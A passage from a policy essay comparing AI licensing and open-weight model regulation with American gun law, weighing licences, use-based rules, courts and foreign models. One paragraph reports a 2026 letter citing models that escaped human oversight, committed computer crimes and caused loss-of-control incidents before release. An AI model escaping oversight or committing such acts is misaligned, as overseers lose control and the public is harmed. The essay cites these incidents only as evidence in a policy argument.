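Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, took the worry further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He predicted that a few companies would have full use of powerful models while everyone else got a restricted version, and that ambitious people would then steal the weights or take over the organisations that held them. He thought controls on computing power would fail too, because gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards to train a model.

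The two objections can both be true. Anyone could ignore a licence, but it could still hand the industry to a few firms if honest small developers obeyed it and dishonest ones didn't. Dealers make the same complaint about gun rules, with some justification. But licensing ordinary gun makers didn't reduce them to a handful, because the licence is cheap and easy to get. An AI licence that required months of expensive testing for each model would be much more likely to favour rich companies.

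Other critics doubt that governments can design such a licence well. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist, examined whether the FDA's system of testing and approving drugs would suit frontier AI, and thought a simple copy would fit badly, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product. Ben's weekend illustrates the problem, since an approved drug doesn't change after the patient takes it home. Ho (2024), in a law review article on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, warns that lawyers often propose AI rules that are technically impossible and computer scientists propose ones that may be illegal.

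### The case for licensing only the most capable models

Supporters of licensing mostly don't want to license Ana or Ben. When OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to Congress in 2023, he asked for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal, but it argues that a licence would be especially inadequate if it covered only the largest efforts. Later that year OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days, which contributors to the legal publication Lawfare saw as proof that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

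The events of 2026 have strengthened the case for rules that apply before a developer has customers. Howard had argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups pointed to models that had escaped human oversight and even committed computer crimes, and to loss-of-control incidents with models that companies had not released. If a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, a rule that takes effect with the first customer is too late. This argument applies to very few builders, however. It supports close supervision of frontier developers and perhaps large start-ups, but gives no reason to supervise someone who fine-tunes a model that is already public.

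Opponents suspect the motives of the companies that ask for regulation. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, argues that the largest firms want federal rules that would restrict open-source rivals. The firms would gain from such rules, but so far federal policy has gone the other way, since the August framework reviews closed models and exempts open American ones. Open models have wealthy supporters too. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August letter that the country should judge its lead in AI by whether it builds a strong open ecosystem rather than by a single frontier model. According to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, which it said lower costs across many industries.

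Microsoft's two positions could be consistent, since a government could license the few models at the frontier and leave everything below it open. This arrangement would become unstable if open models came close enough to the frontier to need licences themselves, and they already lag by only four to seven months.

### Regulating what people do with AI

Howard proposed regulating use instead. He wanted special rules for risky applications such as medicine, a duty to disclose connections between AI and sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for equipment that an attacker would need, such as machines that make DNA. The gun writer in Shooting News Weekly would similarly forbid AI to control dams, power plants and pipelines, and would keep it away from weapons and dangerous chemicals in most situations.

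The people who must obey these rules are easy to find, so a government can inspect a power company or a laboratory supplier without knowing what Ben does at home. The rules work better against accidents and careless deployment than against deliberate harm, since a rule about how a dam's operator may use AI won't deter someone planning to attack the dam. Securing DNA equipment is the exception, because it would stop an attacker whatever software he had used.

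Gun law also regulates use, most obviously by punishing murder, but legislators have never thought that was enough. They bar some people from having guns because punishment comes after someone is dead and doesn't deter everyone. The argument for prevention is stronger when one person could kill thousands.

The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years while leaving them free to regulate use. It would also have regulated development itself by requiring the largest developers to assess the risk of catastrophe before release and submit to outside audits. AI Central's *Free to Build* presented the draft, a White House order and a state bill as agreement that governments should regulate how people use AI but not how they build it, which is only partly true of the draft.

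### Testing the gun comparison

The most obvious difference between home gunsmiths and open-source AI builders is how easily their work can be copied. A home gunsmith has to build a second rifle to arm a second person, but once Ben posts his model, another copy takes him no extra work. Gun law allows home making partly because it is slow, and kits strained the law by making it fast. A published model is more like a printable gun file than a gun, except that the user of a file still has to make the gun.

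AI models also have far more uses than guns. Nearly everyone who downloads one wants to write software, translate documents or analyse data, so restricting downloads would mostly affect harmless people. Background checks do too, but they delay an honest buyer by only a few minutes, whereas a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain level would deny honest users those models entirely.

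The Second Amendment protects the right to own guns, and since *Deare* the Fifth Circuit has applied it to selling them too. No American court appears to have treated an AI model as an arm, so publishers of weights would more likely rely on the First Amendment. In the Third Circuit, they would first have to show that publishing weights is expressive. That might be difficult because people can't read weights as they read source code, although researchers do study them and learn from them. The Constitution may therefore let governments restrict AI more than guns, but a licensing requirement for AI could still spend years in the courts.

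The comparison works better when it comes to finding builders. Companies train the largest models in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so a regulator can find them at least as easily as ATF can find a gun factory. People who run or adjust a finished model are harder to spot, because small models run on a laptop and anyone with a credit card can rent chips for larger ones. Home AI builders can already work out of sight with easily available tools, a position home gun makers reached only when 3D printers became cheap.

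The comparison with guns is weakest at the border, because a foreign gun has to pass through customs, while model weights arrive over the internet. Hedlin lists GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen among the most capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese. An American licence would not apply to the companies that make them, and if it discouraged American companies from publishing weights, Ben would start from a Chinese model.

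American law can still affect foreign models that are too large for a home computer, because most people use them through companies that host them on their own servers. The Manhattan Institute's policy brief lists Amazon and Microsoft among these hosts. A rule could require hosts to test a model before offering it, wherever it came from, much as a licensed dealer must mark a home-made gun before selling it. It would not cover people who run the model on their own machines.

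The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain to bring more developers back to American models. Congress would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they cooperated on security, for instance to prevent the theft of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open versions on a predictable schedule. Independent evaluators would check the models before release, and home builders would remain as free as they are now. The weak point is the schedule, because an evaluator who found a problem a week before a promised release would be under pressure to let it through, and nobody could take the model back afterwards.
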